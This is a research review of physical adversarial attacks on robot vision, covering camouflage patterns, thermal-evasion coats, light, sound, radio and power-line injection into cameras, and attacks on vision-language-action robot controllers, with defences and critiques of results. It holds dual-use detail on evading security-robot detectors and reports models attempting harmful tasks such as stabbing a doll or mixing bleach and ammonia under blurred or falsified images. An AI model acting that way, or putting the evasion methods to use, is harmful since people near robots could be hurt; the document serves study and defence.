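Brown and colleagues introduced the printed patch in 2017, showing that a small region of an image could determine a classifier's answer almost regardless of the rest of the scene. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on stop signs, and a classifier then labeled the signs as speed limit signs. Thys and colleagues (2019) used a printed board to hide the person holding it from a person detector.

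A flat board works only from the front. Xu and colleagues (2020) designed a T-shirt pattern that allowed for creases in the cloth, but it also worked only from the front. Later researchers therefore computed patterns for the entire surface of a body or vehicle, which requires a three-dimensional model of that body or vehicle.

### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) built such a model from photographs. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs in space. In the usual version, a blob can have a different colour from each direction. This reproduces reflections well, but it also lets the attacker's optimiser give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no real paint can do. Lou and colleagues therefore stored the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, its metallic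 sheen and the light that falls on it. This let them relight the car as if at noon or in fog, and a second model adjusted the background to match.

They also changed how the program picks its views. With several older methods, the detector kept finding the car from roughly the same directions, because of the car's shape and the parts that camouflage doesn't cover. If the program samples all views equally, progress on easy views can drown out these hard ones. Lou and colleagues gave each type of view i a running difficulty score s, based on how well the detector had recently done there, and sampled views with

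probability of view i = exp(sᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼ ÷ τ) over all views j

The parameter τ controls how strongly the program favours hard views. It was set to 1, so a view one point more difficult than another comes up 2.7 times as often.

The simulated test used 4,320 images for each pattern, covering six kinds of weather, four distances up to 20 m and views from all sides. Average precision (AP, the single-class version of mAP) at an overlap of 0.5, averaged over six detectors, fell from 0.61 for a plain car to 0.07 for the camouflaged one. Without the preference for hard views, AP still fell to 0.10, so most of the effect did not depend on that preference.

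For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi and took about 1,200 photographs per pattern from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 5 to 12 m for a real car. The detector was YOLOv3, an old model that they had designed the pattern against. AP fell from 0.91 to 0.28, a modest improvement on the 0.33 reached with ACTIVE, the best older pattern.

Results for the older patterns in the same test show that simulation can be unreliable. One pattern, GCAC, cut YOLOv3's AP to 0.12 in simulation, but AP was 0.56 on the toy car and 0.82 in low light. The new pattern was also less effective on the toy, where AP was 0.28 compared with 0.02 in simulation, but changes in lighting weakened it less. A toy at half a metre produces an image of the right size but does not reproduce the paint, dirt, curved glass and moving reflections of a full-sized car. The experiment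 also measured only the detector's output and did not test whether a vehicle would brake.

### Clothing for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so coloured ink makes little difference. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put small squares of insulating material on the inside of a coat. The squares hold back body heat and appear dark in the thermal image, but the coat looks ordinary to the eye. The optimiser could only move and turn the squares on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. The researchers made the model's surface from real thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors.

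In simulation, success rose with the number of squares of insulation, then declined slightly. In earlier work by the same group, fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. This may be because an evenly cool body still has the outline of a person, whereas scattered dark squares break it up.

Eight volunteers took part in the physical tests. In the main one, volunteers turned on the spot, 3, 5 or 7 m from the camera, in three versions of the coat, and the researchers took 6,000 frames from 100 videos. The share of people that YOLOv9 missed in these frames was:

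| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Squares in random places | 27% | 23% |
| Squares in computed places | 80% | 77% |

The random squares used the same material, so the difference of more than 50 points comes from the computed arrangement. The detector missed at least 77% of people wearing the pattern at every angle tested. The miss rate fell from 81% to 61% when the wearer's crossed arms covered part of the pattern. Above about 30°C, the pattern fades because the squares are nearly as warm as the body.

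Two scoring choices make the attack look more effective. Zhu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7 and found that the attack's success rate rises with the threshold, so a robot with a lower setting would miss fewer people. They also counted a person as found only if a box overlapped the true position by more than half. A box round someone's legs therefore counts as a miss, though it might well be enough for a security robot to raise an alarm. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) uses the same overlap rule for printed shirts and trousers.

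Distance is the more serious limitation. The computed coat hid more than 78% of people facing the camera at 3 to 8 m, but its effect dropped quickly beyond 8 m because the squares became too small in the image. A patrol robot may therefore detect someone approaching in such a coat at first and lose them only when they are close. A tracker that has followed the person from further away would then have earlier detections indicating that someone is there.

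Clothing can still mislead detectors that combine thermal and ordinary cameras. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing designed to do this. Volunteers wore it in groups of two to four, and the researchers tested 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. The clothing evaded several detectors that fuse the two kinds of image in different ways. Because one garment has to work against both cameras, it needs special materials as well as a printed pattern.

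### Patches seen from above

The natural place for a pattern meant to fool a drone is a vehicle's roof. Woo and Lee compared roof patches with strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests the strips worked better, lowering the detector's scores by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. In physical tests, which they credit to Du and colleagues (2022), the roof patch worked better. In a street filmed from about 40 m up, the detector's average score for a car with a roof patch was 20% to 34% of its normal level, compared with 43% for one car and 75% for another when strips were used. The strips work only in the right position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

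An average score is a poor measure of how often the detector missed the car. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in every frame, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car in all of them. If the score falls to zero in two-thirds of the frames and stays at 0.9 in the rest, the average is still 0.3, but the detector finds the car in one frame out of three.

Shrestha and colleagues counted misses and found a much smaller effect. Their computed decals, 2 m across, made four detectors miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found without a decal. Uncomputed decals of the same size made them miss 1% to 5%, and the computed design added at most 2.6 percentage points to the miss rate. Results varied far more among segmentation models. One failed on 77% of vehicles with the computed decal and 17% with the uncomputed one, while another failed on fewer than 2% with either. Against the model used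 to design it, the computed decal's success rate in near-vertical views fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 m to 4% at 50 to 63 m.

They also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of heights, the decal never stopped the detector from finding the vehicle. The test was too small to tell whether printing had weakened the decal, which had a 12% success rate in simulation. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which is still 5% when p is 13%. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera poses, which makes the 13% limit less certain.

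Woo and Lee's digital results differ, possibly because their attack used a different detector, smaller vehicles and looser restrictions on the pattern. In both studies, however, a plain covering caused much of the drop in detection, and a success rate reported without that comparison would not show this.

### Can another detector spot the pattern?

The main practical objection to computed patterns is that many are garish. Adam Van Etten of IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, tested how easily a detector could spot them. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, he laid ten published patches over satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. The detector scored an F1 of 0.999 out of 1. A defender could run such a patch detector alongside the normal one and find a hidden object by its pattern.

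In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) designed 24 new patches, most of them partly transparent, to hide vehicles in drone images. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. But a patch detector trained on ten of them found the full set with an average F1 of 0.68, 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score on bare vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

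Two patches avoided this trade-off. Both were black and white, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspects the scores were low because the patches looked quite different from the detector's training examples. The defender could add black-and-white patches to the training set, but the attacker could then choose another style, and the study does not establish how many styles a reliable patch detector would need. All the patches in the study were digital overlays.

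One way to answer the objection is to make the pattern look ordinary. The Fraunhofer study used the colours of existing camouflage and let the optimiser move only 256 points. Each point gives its colour to the area nearest to it, so the result looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage that armies wear. The pattern barely worked as a patch laid over people in photographs, where AP fell from 0.45 with a random version to 0.39 at best. It worked better as clothing on computer-generated people, cutting AP from 0.70 to 0.26 in the best case.

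The disguise depends on the pattern's exact colours as well as its shapes. When the researchers recoloured the finished pattern with another camouflage palette, most of the effect disappeared. Fading, washing or a different dye might also weaken it, but the researchers did not test real fabric.

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, instead penalised visible differences between the patch and the part of an aircraft it covered. The resulting patches were about a third closer to the original colours than conspicuous ones and worked as well: mAP fell from almost 100% to 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for the conspicuous patches and about 69% for plain black or white ones. But each patch had to work in only one of five photographs, and none were printed. Given the gap between single-image and general patterns in Shrestha and colleagues'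 experiment, the camouflage would probably work much less well when painted on a real aircraft.

Zhu and colleagues' coat avoids the problem by hiding the pattern from the eye, though someone using a thermal camera could still notice the dark squares. For vehicles, *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that textures that are practical to apply generally hide a vehicle less well than unrestricted ones. Changes to the vehicle's shape recovered most of the loss, but they require building something onto the vehicle as well as painting it.

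### Does the pattern work on a different model?

An attacker without access to the target's model depends on transfer. Lou and colleagues designed their vehicle camouflage on YOLOv3 and tested it in simulation on several others, with these results for AP:

| Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used for the design) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| YOLOX | 0.74 | 0.03 |
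| PVT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| GLIP | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The attack transferred almost perfectly to some conventional detectors. GLIP and DINO, which Lou and colleagues describe as vision foundation models, detected the plain car more reliably, and their performance fell much less under attack. A robot with a stronger detector than the ones attackers commonly practise on may therefore be considerably harder to mislead.

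The same pattern can affect models with similar names differently. *VFACamou* (2026) compares several clothing patterns on eight detectors. One older pattern, AdvYolo, has an attack score of 47.78 against YOLOv8 but only 0.12 against YOLOv9. The Fraunhofer camouflage, designed on one version of YOLOv10, reduced AP by an average of 0.37 across YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, with reductions for individual models ranging from 0.18 to 0.51.

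Designers usually make a pattern work against several models by adding the models' scores together in the objective. Zhu and colleagues used this method with three detectors to make a second coat. In physical tests, DINO missed 19% of people wearing the original coat and 57% of people wearing the new one. For YOLOv8, the share rose from 50% to 68%. Designing against more models mostly requires more computing time, since all three models are public. The single-model pattern already took about six hours on a server with eight graphics cards.

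This success may not extend to every unknown detector. The nine test models were mostly close relatives of the three used in the design: other versions of YOLO, other members of the DETR family, and two successors of Faster R-CNN. A detector would be harder to fool if its manufacturer trained it on the company's own images or used a different kind of model. The attacker also can't test the coat on someone else's robot beforehand, so an intruder would discover that it doesn't work only when the alarm goes off.

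## How can light, sound or radio signals disturb a camera from a distance?

An attacker who can't reach a robot's camera can disturb it with a signal. Light enters through the lens, sound acts on the motion sensors that keep some cameras steady, and radio waves or a disturbed power supply act on the electronics. Unlike mud or a printed pattern, a signal can start at a chosen moment and change while it runs. The distance is often only a few metres, and in the best-known experiment with sound it was 10 cm.

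### Dazzling

Each cell of an image sensor can hold only a limited charge. Once a cell is full, extra light doesn't raise its output, so the area around a bright lamp turns solid white. Charge can also spill into neighbouring cells, and light scattered inside the lens puts a haze over the rest of the frame. A person beside the lamp disappears from the image, and one further to the side loses contrast.

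Automatic exposure then darkens whatever is left. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, pointed a projector at a camera and measured how much darker a sheet of white paper became in the image as they turned up the light. The results fitted a simple formula, with both kinds of light measured at the camera:

remaining brightness of the scene = ambient light ÷ (ambient light + added light)

Outdoor ambient light measured 40,000 lux at noon, 4,000 at dusk and 30 at night. If a camera shortened its exposure to compensate for a lamp that adds 4,000 lux at the lens, the scene would appear at 91% of its normal brightness at noon and 50% at dusk. The same calculation gives less than 1% at night, although a real camera can shorten its exposure only so far.

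Dazzling simply denies the camera a usable picture, and the white area in the image reveals the attack. Man and colleagues consider such attacks easy for tamper detection to catch. Most later research has looked for signals that leave the picture usable but put something false in it.

### How a flickering light becomes stripes

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which means that the sensor exposes and reads the image one row at a time, usually from top to bottom. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car camera with 1,088 rows that takes 30 millionths of a second to read each one. The last row therefore starts about 33 thousandths of a second after the first. If the light changes during that time, some rows receive more of it than others, and the picture shows horizontal bands:

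number of bands = flicker frequency × readout time

A lamp on 50 Hz mains brightens and dims 100 times a second, which gives 100 × 0.033 s = 3.3 bands. People see a steady light because the eye cannot follow flicker faster than about 50 to 90 Hz.

The bands are sharp only if the exposure is short. Each row collects light throughout its exposure, so with an exposure of 1/100 of a second, every row takes in one full cycle of the mains flicker and the bands vanish. Guo and colleagues found the same limit when they tested their attack in a scale model of a road. It worked well at exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, but at 1/250 it never produced the intended error. A longer exposure is not a simple defence for moving machines, because they tend to need short exposures to avoid motion blur.

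Distance also weakens the bands. In the earlier example, a person 50 m away is 34 rows tall, and a sensor this fast reads those rows in about a thousandth of a second. At an exposure of 1/500 of a second, the rows showing the head and the feet share half of their exposure time, so any bands on the person are faint. At 10 m, the person fills 170 rows, and the head and feet rows share no exposure time.

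An attacker also has to keep the bands in place. The bands roll through the picture if the flicker doesn't match the camera's frame rate. The object also grows and moves within the frame as a vehicle approaches. Guo and colleagues built a system called GhostStripe that tracks the vehicle with a laser rangefinder and adjusts coloured LED lamps accordingly. The lamps shine on a traffic sign, so the attacker doesn't have to aim at the lens.

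They tested it with a real car driving at about 10 km/h, 10 to 32 m from a stop sign. Flicker without timing control made the software misread the sign in 54.5% of frames on average, but the wrong answers kept changing. Timing control raised the average to 81.5%, and about half of all frames gave the same wrong answer. A more demanding version, which used a sensor clamped to the camera's power cable, made the software report a wrong sign chosen by the attacker in 83.2% of frames. The 94% and 97% in the paper's summary come from the best runs. Speeds up to 30 km/h made no clear difference, but strong ambient light weakened the attack in the scale model.

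The detector still found the sign and boxed it accurately. Only the small classifier that reads the sign was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that stripes can hide a person. An older experiment comes closer to showing this. According to Guo and colleagues, Köhler and colleagues (2021) recorded the stripes that a laser produces when it shines into a lens, then laid them over other images, where detectors missed up to 75% of objects. That attack requires someone to keep a laser on the lens.

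### Projected images

A projector would normally have to stand in front of an object to overlay a picture on it in the camera's view. Man and colleagues avoided this by using lens flare. A little of the light from a bright source bounces between the glass surfaces inside a lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor as faint shapes called ghosts. In the simplest case, a ghost appears on the opposite side of the image centre from the source. A light bulb produces a ghost of a single colour, but a projector can produce one that contains a coarse picture.

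The projected picture gets coarser as the projector moves away, from 32 by 32 dots at 1 m to 2 by 2 at 5 m. When the researchers projected shrunken pictures of traffic signs, the classifier recognised the intended sign in 41% of attempts at 1 m and 10% at 5 m. Patterns computed to make the classifier err worked better. Outdoors, with a camera on a car's bonnet about 4 m from the projector, they made the classifier mistake one sign for another in 51% of attempts at dusk, 43% at night and none at noon.

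Two features of the tests make the attack look easier than it would be against a security robot. The researchers cut the ghost out of each picture and gave it to the classifier, so in most tests no detector had to find it first. And when they attacked a home security camera from 1 m, the classifier had no category for people, so they used six pictures of things such as sunglasses and a sweatshirt, shown on a monitor, as stand-ins for an intruder. The 100% success rate in that test is therefore weak evidence about real intruders. An attacker would also need to track a moving camera accurately, or the ghosts would hit the object only occasionally.

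These results are from 2020. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) develops the method further and adds defences. Other researchers project onto the object itself, which avoids the aiming problem, but passers-by can see the projection. Guo and colleagues mention an attack that uses an infrared laser to avoid being seen, though it works only on cameras without an infrared filter. In more recent experiments, researchers aim spotlights at robots controlled by vision-language-action models.

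### Paired lights and false distances

Some robots and many drones measure distance with a stereo camera, from the shift of a point between its two images:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the lenses ÷ shift between the two images

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a point 4 m away shifts by 1,000 × 0.12 ÷ 4 = 30 pixels between the two images. If two identical lamps stand side by side 4 m away and each shines mainly into one of the lenses, each image has one very bright spot, and the software matches the spots although they come from different lamps. If the lamps are a metre apart, the shift can come out as 280 pixels, so the software calculates a distance of 43 cm and the robot detects an obstacle right in front of it.

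*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used two projectors to make a commercial drone measure false distances, from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. The drone reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 m, and the attack could create a false one within that range from up to 13 m away at night. In a daytime flight with the projectors 7 m away, the drone stopped in the air even though the pilot was pushing it forward. In another test, two strong torches made the drone drift off course while it was following a person.

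Zhou and colleagues report that the attack can fail in strong light, or when the drone flies fast or high. They ran their daytime tests at 4,000 lux, the level that Man and colleagues measured at dusk. In their bad-weather tests, where the attack worked, the drone flew at 1 m a second and 2 to 3 m above the ground.

The attack changes only where the machine locates something, not what it recognises. It makes a robot that stops in front of obstacles halt. The paired lamps work only while someone aims them, unlike the scratches that He and colleagues designed, which use light already in the scene.

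### Sound that shakes the picture

Cameras with image stabilisation contain tiny motion sensors, such as gyroscopes. In these gyroscopes, a small mass vibrates on springs, and rotation deflects it. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency can make it swing even when the camera is still. The electronics sample the swing too slowly to follow it, so they record a much slower movement, just as a spoked wheel on film can seem to turn slowly. The stabiliser then moves the lens or the image to correct for this false motion, which blurs the picture.

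Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, mounted a smartphone in a car as its camera and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. A loudspeaker about 10 cm from the phone played sounds computed for each scene. The resulting blur hid a chosen person or car in 98.3% of frames. It caused a chosen object that wasn't there to be detected in 43.7%, and caused one object to be recognized as another in 43.1%.

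The figure for hiding comes from 600 frames, all taken from four five-second videos of four scenes. The figure is still plausible because blur removes the outlines detectors rely on. Creating a specific false detection is harder, with success rates ranging from 17% for a truck on a city street to 76% for a bus at a crossroads. The loudspeaker moved with the car during the test. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a speaker at the roadside, but it would have to work from much farther away and on a passing target.

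Much of the later work simulates the blur in software, including *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), which attacks object trackers. *TPatch* (2024) combines sound with a printed pattern designed to mislead the detector only when sound blurs the image, so the print seems harmless otherwise.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound-based attack on drones that follow a person with a camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the camera level. The sound makes the gimbal swing the camera slightly to one side, and the tracker switches to another person nearby. In simulation, the drone switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost both targets in another 18.6%. The paper reports an overall success rate of 95.5% in physical tests on a commercial drone, some of them in flight.

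Strong wind alone made one simulated tracker lose its target in 75% of trials, so causing a tracker to lose its target is a modest result for an attack. But wind never made that tracker settle on the wrong person. Trackers designed to be more robust switched targets more often than simple ones, because they kept following the corrupted track when a simple tracker would have stopped.

The main version of the attack is hardly remote, because it requires a small vibrating device on the drone, which someone might attach during servicing, and a second person walking within a few metres of the target. Li and colleagues also consider long-range sound and laser-induced vibration. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say that powerful pulsed lasers have been used on gyroscopes only in the laboratory.

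### Radio waves and the power supply

Each cell in a camera's sensor produces a small voltage, which the camera then converts into a number. Wires and circuit tracks can act as aerials, so a strong radio signal can add to these voltages before they are converted. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used such signals to produce rainbow-like colours in the picture. The false colours survived the camera's image processing and caused serious errors in current object detectors. Checks on the digital data don't detect the attack, because the picture is already wrong when it becomes digital.

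Radio interference is difficult at long range because, in open space, the field strength halves each time the distance doubles. A metal housing weakens the field further. The interference can also be detected using the image sensor's calibration cells, some of which are permanently covered so that no light reaches them. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) reports that the values of these covered cells change consistently under attack.

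*CamPI*, a paper from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, also produces stripes, but through the camera's power supply. A sensor that reads its rows one after another can record a changing supply voltage much as it records a flickering lamp. The researchers tested computed stripes on seven classifiers in simulation, then injected signals into real cameras and disrupted recognition there too. The attack needs no lamp or printed pattern in the scene, but it does require access to the power line, which is inside the machine on a battery-powered robot.

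### Compared with a bag over the lens

| Interference | Equipment | Timing and aim | What a bystander may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag or mud | Almost none | Reach the camera once | Someone touching the robot, then a covered lens |
| Dazzling | Lamp or laser | Keep the light on the lens | A bright light |
| Flickering light (Guo and colleagues) | Controlled lamps and a vehicle tracker | Match the camera's readout | What looks like ordinary lighting |
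| Projected ghosts (Man and colleagues) | Projector with a zoom lens | Aim precisely at the lens | Little outside the narrow beam |
| Paired lights (Zhou and colleagues) | Two projectors or strong torches | Aim roughly at both lenses | Two lights that follow the machine |
| Sound (Ji and colleagues) | Signal generator, amplifier and loudspeaker | Match the motion sensor, at close range | A loudspeaker beside the camera |
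| Power supply (*CamPI*) | Signal source on the power line | Match the camera's readout | Nothing in the scene |

The effect of a signal ends when the source stops or the robot moves out of range, whereas mud stays on a lens until someone wipes it off. In Guo and colleagues' test, a car at 10 km/h crossed the 22 m stretch in about eight seconds, and at 30 km/h it would take less than three. A robot that stops when it loses sight can carry on afterwards, but one that keeps driving may hit someone in those few seconds.

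Most attacks that use light, sound or radio signals leave no mark on the robot, so a technician who examines it afterwards will find a clean lens and a working camera.

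## What changes when one AI model turns camera images into robot actions?

In the robots described so far, a detector produces boxes and a separate planner decides what to do. Engineers write the planner's rules in advance, for example to stop whenever a person is within two metres. Many newer robots use one large model, trained on images and text, for both jobs. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a robot told to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The model interprets the scene, infers what the speaker wants and produces a plan on the spot.

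In some robots this model is a VLM, which writes a plan in words, such as "pick up the banana, put it in the blue basket", for other software to carry out. A VLA produces the movements itself. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure of a VLA. Visual encoders turn the camera images into lists of numbers, and a text encoder does the same with the instruction. A language model combines the two into "action tokens", which a decoder converts into arm movements. General-purpose models such as Claude can also steer an arm directly or use a VLA to do it, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that newer models do better with the VLA.

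When one model turns camera images into actions, a bad image can affect which instructions the robot accepts as well as what it recognises. If mud hides a person from a separate detector, the planner's rule about people isn't triggered, but the rule itself stays the same. In a single model, the same network uses the same picture to recognise a doll and to determine whether an instruction to stab it is acceptable. The design also removes the detector's confidence threshold. Given a black frame, a detector returns an empty list, and an engineer can decide in advance what the robot does then, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model still returns a movement.

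### Harmful instructions under blurred cameras

In early November 2026, Robocurve, a US company that tests robot safety, published the RoboSpoof experiment in a paper titled *You Can't See Everything*. Five AI models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, lists them as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model received images from three cameras, chose a movement, and received new images after each movement. According to Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), the cameras had low resolution and all the models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

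Robocurve gave the models five tasks that a safe robot should refuse: stabbing an object that was actually a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing bleach with ammonia, and making someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. Each model tried each task 12 times with clear images, 12 with blurred images and 12 with falsified images. In the falsified images, the doll and the power strip looked like apples, the toaster looked like a saucepan, and the chemicals were labelled as ordinary drinks.

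| Images | Trials with an attempt (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Falsified | 291 | 97% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted blur best, making attempts in 45% of its 60 blurred trials. The other four models made attempts in 97% to 100% of theirs. With falsified images, Gemini's rate rose to 85%, and the other four models made attempts in every trial.

Gemini's nine exceptions probably all came from the power strip task. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) quotes Robocurve's figure of 100% for the doll, the toxic gas and the toaster, and Antipov reports that the models also agreed every time to make the drink, the only other task. Something other than the strip's appearance, perhaps the wording of the instruction, may have revealed the danger.

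The 97% is less revealing than it looks, because the models' perception failed but their judgement was reasonable given what they saw. According to ASCII.jp, the instruction in the doll task was to stab the object on the table. If a model sees an apple there, the request is harmless, and a person watching the same screen would probably carry it out too.

The blur result is more worrying because the loss of detail is visible in the image. A cautious person who could not make out the object on the table would look more closely before using a knife on it, but the models tried to stab it in 85% of blurred trials. In the drink task, where the label was the main sign of danger, they made an attempt in 97% of blurred trials.

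Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about a robot with a dirty lens. The researchers altered the images in software and blurred every frame from all three cameras. Condensation on all the lenses might have a similar effect, but a splash of mud would usually leave part of the view sharp. Falsifying the video is a digital rather than a physical attack. The bottles were empty and the power strip was not live, and Robocurve counted attempts rather than harm. Another AI model judged whether an attempt had taken place, and nobody separately checked where the objects ended up.

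The 27% for clear images isn't a stable baseline either. In September 2026 Robocurve published RoboHarm, a simpler test with unaltered images. Human reviewers judged every trial, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80 of 100 harmful tasks and GPT-6 Astra attempted 97. Their combined rate of 88.5% is about the same as RoboSpoof's under blur. All of Fable's 20 refusals came in the doll task. The two tests shared only the doll task and the bleach-and-ammonia task, and RoboSpoof included three models that RoboHarm did not. Blur evidently removes refusals where a model would otherwise refuse, but on many harmful tasks the models rarely refused even with clear images.

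### Lasers, radio waves and sound against learned controllers

Lu and colleagues tested VLAs against real signals. They chose six attacks on cameras, most of them similar to those in the previous section. Four are a blinding laser, a projected image, coloured laser stripes, and ultrasound that blurs the picture by disturbing the stabiliser. The other two use radio interference on the connection that carries the image from the camera. One discolours bands of the picture, and the other makes the receiver join parts of different frames.

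They first simulated all six at three strengths, on four VLAs and four sets of tabletop tasks. Then they directed the signals at a real arm with one camera facing the table and another on the gripper. The attackers had no access to the models. The arm had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere, and the table gives the number of successes in ten attempts:

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
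|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Radio, discoloured bands | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Radio, joined frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The arm succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts without interference and in 12 of 240 under the six attacks. Each cell has only ten attempts, but a drop from ten successes to zero is far too large to be chance.

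The attacks worked both in simulation and on the real arm, but the models that withstood them differed, although Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned. In simulation, even the strongest discoloured bands barely affected π0-fast, which still completed 96% to 99% of tasks in the two easiest sets. On the real arm, the same kind of interference reduced it from ten successes to none. Projected images left π0 above 90% in three of the four simulated sets, but it succeeded only once in ten attempts on the arm. One possible reason is that the models had adapted to the real arm from just one hour of demonstrations, which may have been too little training to cope with the interference.

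The simulation may also have been too easy. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast had memorised how scenes, instructions and movements go together. This may explain why π0-fast still completed 85% of the tasks in one set when a laser pattern made up 90% of the image. A robot that can work nearly blind in a familiar scene will also carry on when someone has moved the objects or put a hand among them.

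When the real arm failed, it opened its gripper and dropped what it held, hit something, picked up the wrong object, or moved erratically, rather than stopping.

### A spotlight, and a cure that cost the robot its colour vision

A much simpler light can also defeat a VLA. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) placed a constant spotlight over a robot's workspace. Their system, FLARE, searches for the most harmful colour, brightness, height and beam width. It runs a simulated arm under one light, records how far the hand strays from its normal path and whether the task fails, and uses the result to choose the next light. The attack is black-box because the search needs only the robot's movements.

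SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, completed 81%, 89% and 58% of the tasks in three simulated sets under normal light. Under the optimised spotlight it completed none, and at worst the robot's hand ended up more than a metre from where it should have been. But spotlights with randomly chosen settings alone cut success to 15%, 8% and 22%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar light, and the optimisation caused the rest. The model had also trained without shadows or reflections, which a spotlight makes stronger.

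Watanabe and colleagues also conclude that the weakness is mainly poor generalisation. They cite LIBERO-PRO, a test in which four leading VLAs fell from at least 90% success to almost zero when objects or tasks changed slightly. Almost any attack will succeed against a model that fragile, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the attack is well designed.

The usual remedy is to train the model on disturbed images too. Lu and colleagues did this with their six camera attacks. Under medium-strength ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the task set, and the models lost only about 3% on clean images. Watanabe and colleagues found that a small average loss like this can hide a serious loss in some cases.

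The researchers trained a second copy of SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness. Under the optimised spotlight, the new model completed 79%, 93% and 47% of the simulated tasks, close to its scores in normal light. It completed up to 90.5% when the researchers removed all colour from its images. During training, a red object had appeared blue or green as often as red, so colour was no use for prediction and the model learned to ignore it.

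This became a handicap on a real robot arm, which was told to pick up either a red ball or a blue one of the same shape. The model without special training succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials. Models trained on random colours reached at most 48.8%, while choosing a ball at random and always grasping it would score 50%. A patrol robot with the same defect would be unable to pick out the person in the red jacket, even though it could follow a person well enough.

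Watanabe and colleagues' solution, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour strength but not hue, so red stays red. With it, the arm picked the right ball in 95% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Protection was weaker in a task where colour did not matter, with a 67.5% success rate under attack.

### An object that attracts the arm

Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, which makes flat patches less effective. The view changes with every movement, and a flat print looks narrow and distorted from a steep angle. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore computed a texture for the entire surface of a mustard bottle. They attacked a controller trained to reach for a can of tomato soup using only its wrist camera.

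The method extends expectation over transformation from single pictures to movements. The program runs the simulated arm for ten steps with the current texture on the bottle. At each step it calculates whether the controller's next movement points the hand towards the bottle, how far the hand will then be from the bottle, and which parts of the image most influence the controller. It changes the texture so that the hand turns towards the bottle, and so that the bottle influences the controller more and the can less. The first rounds use distant views, in which only coarse shapes are visible, and later rounds add fine detail for close range. The computation took about five hours on one consumer graphics card.

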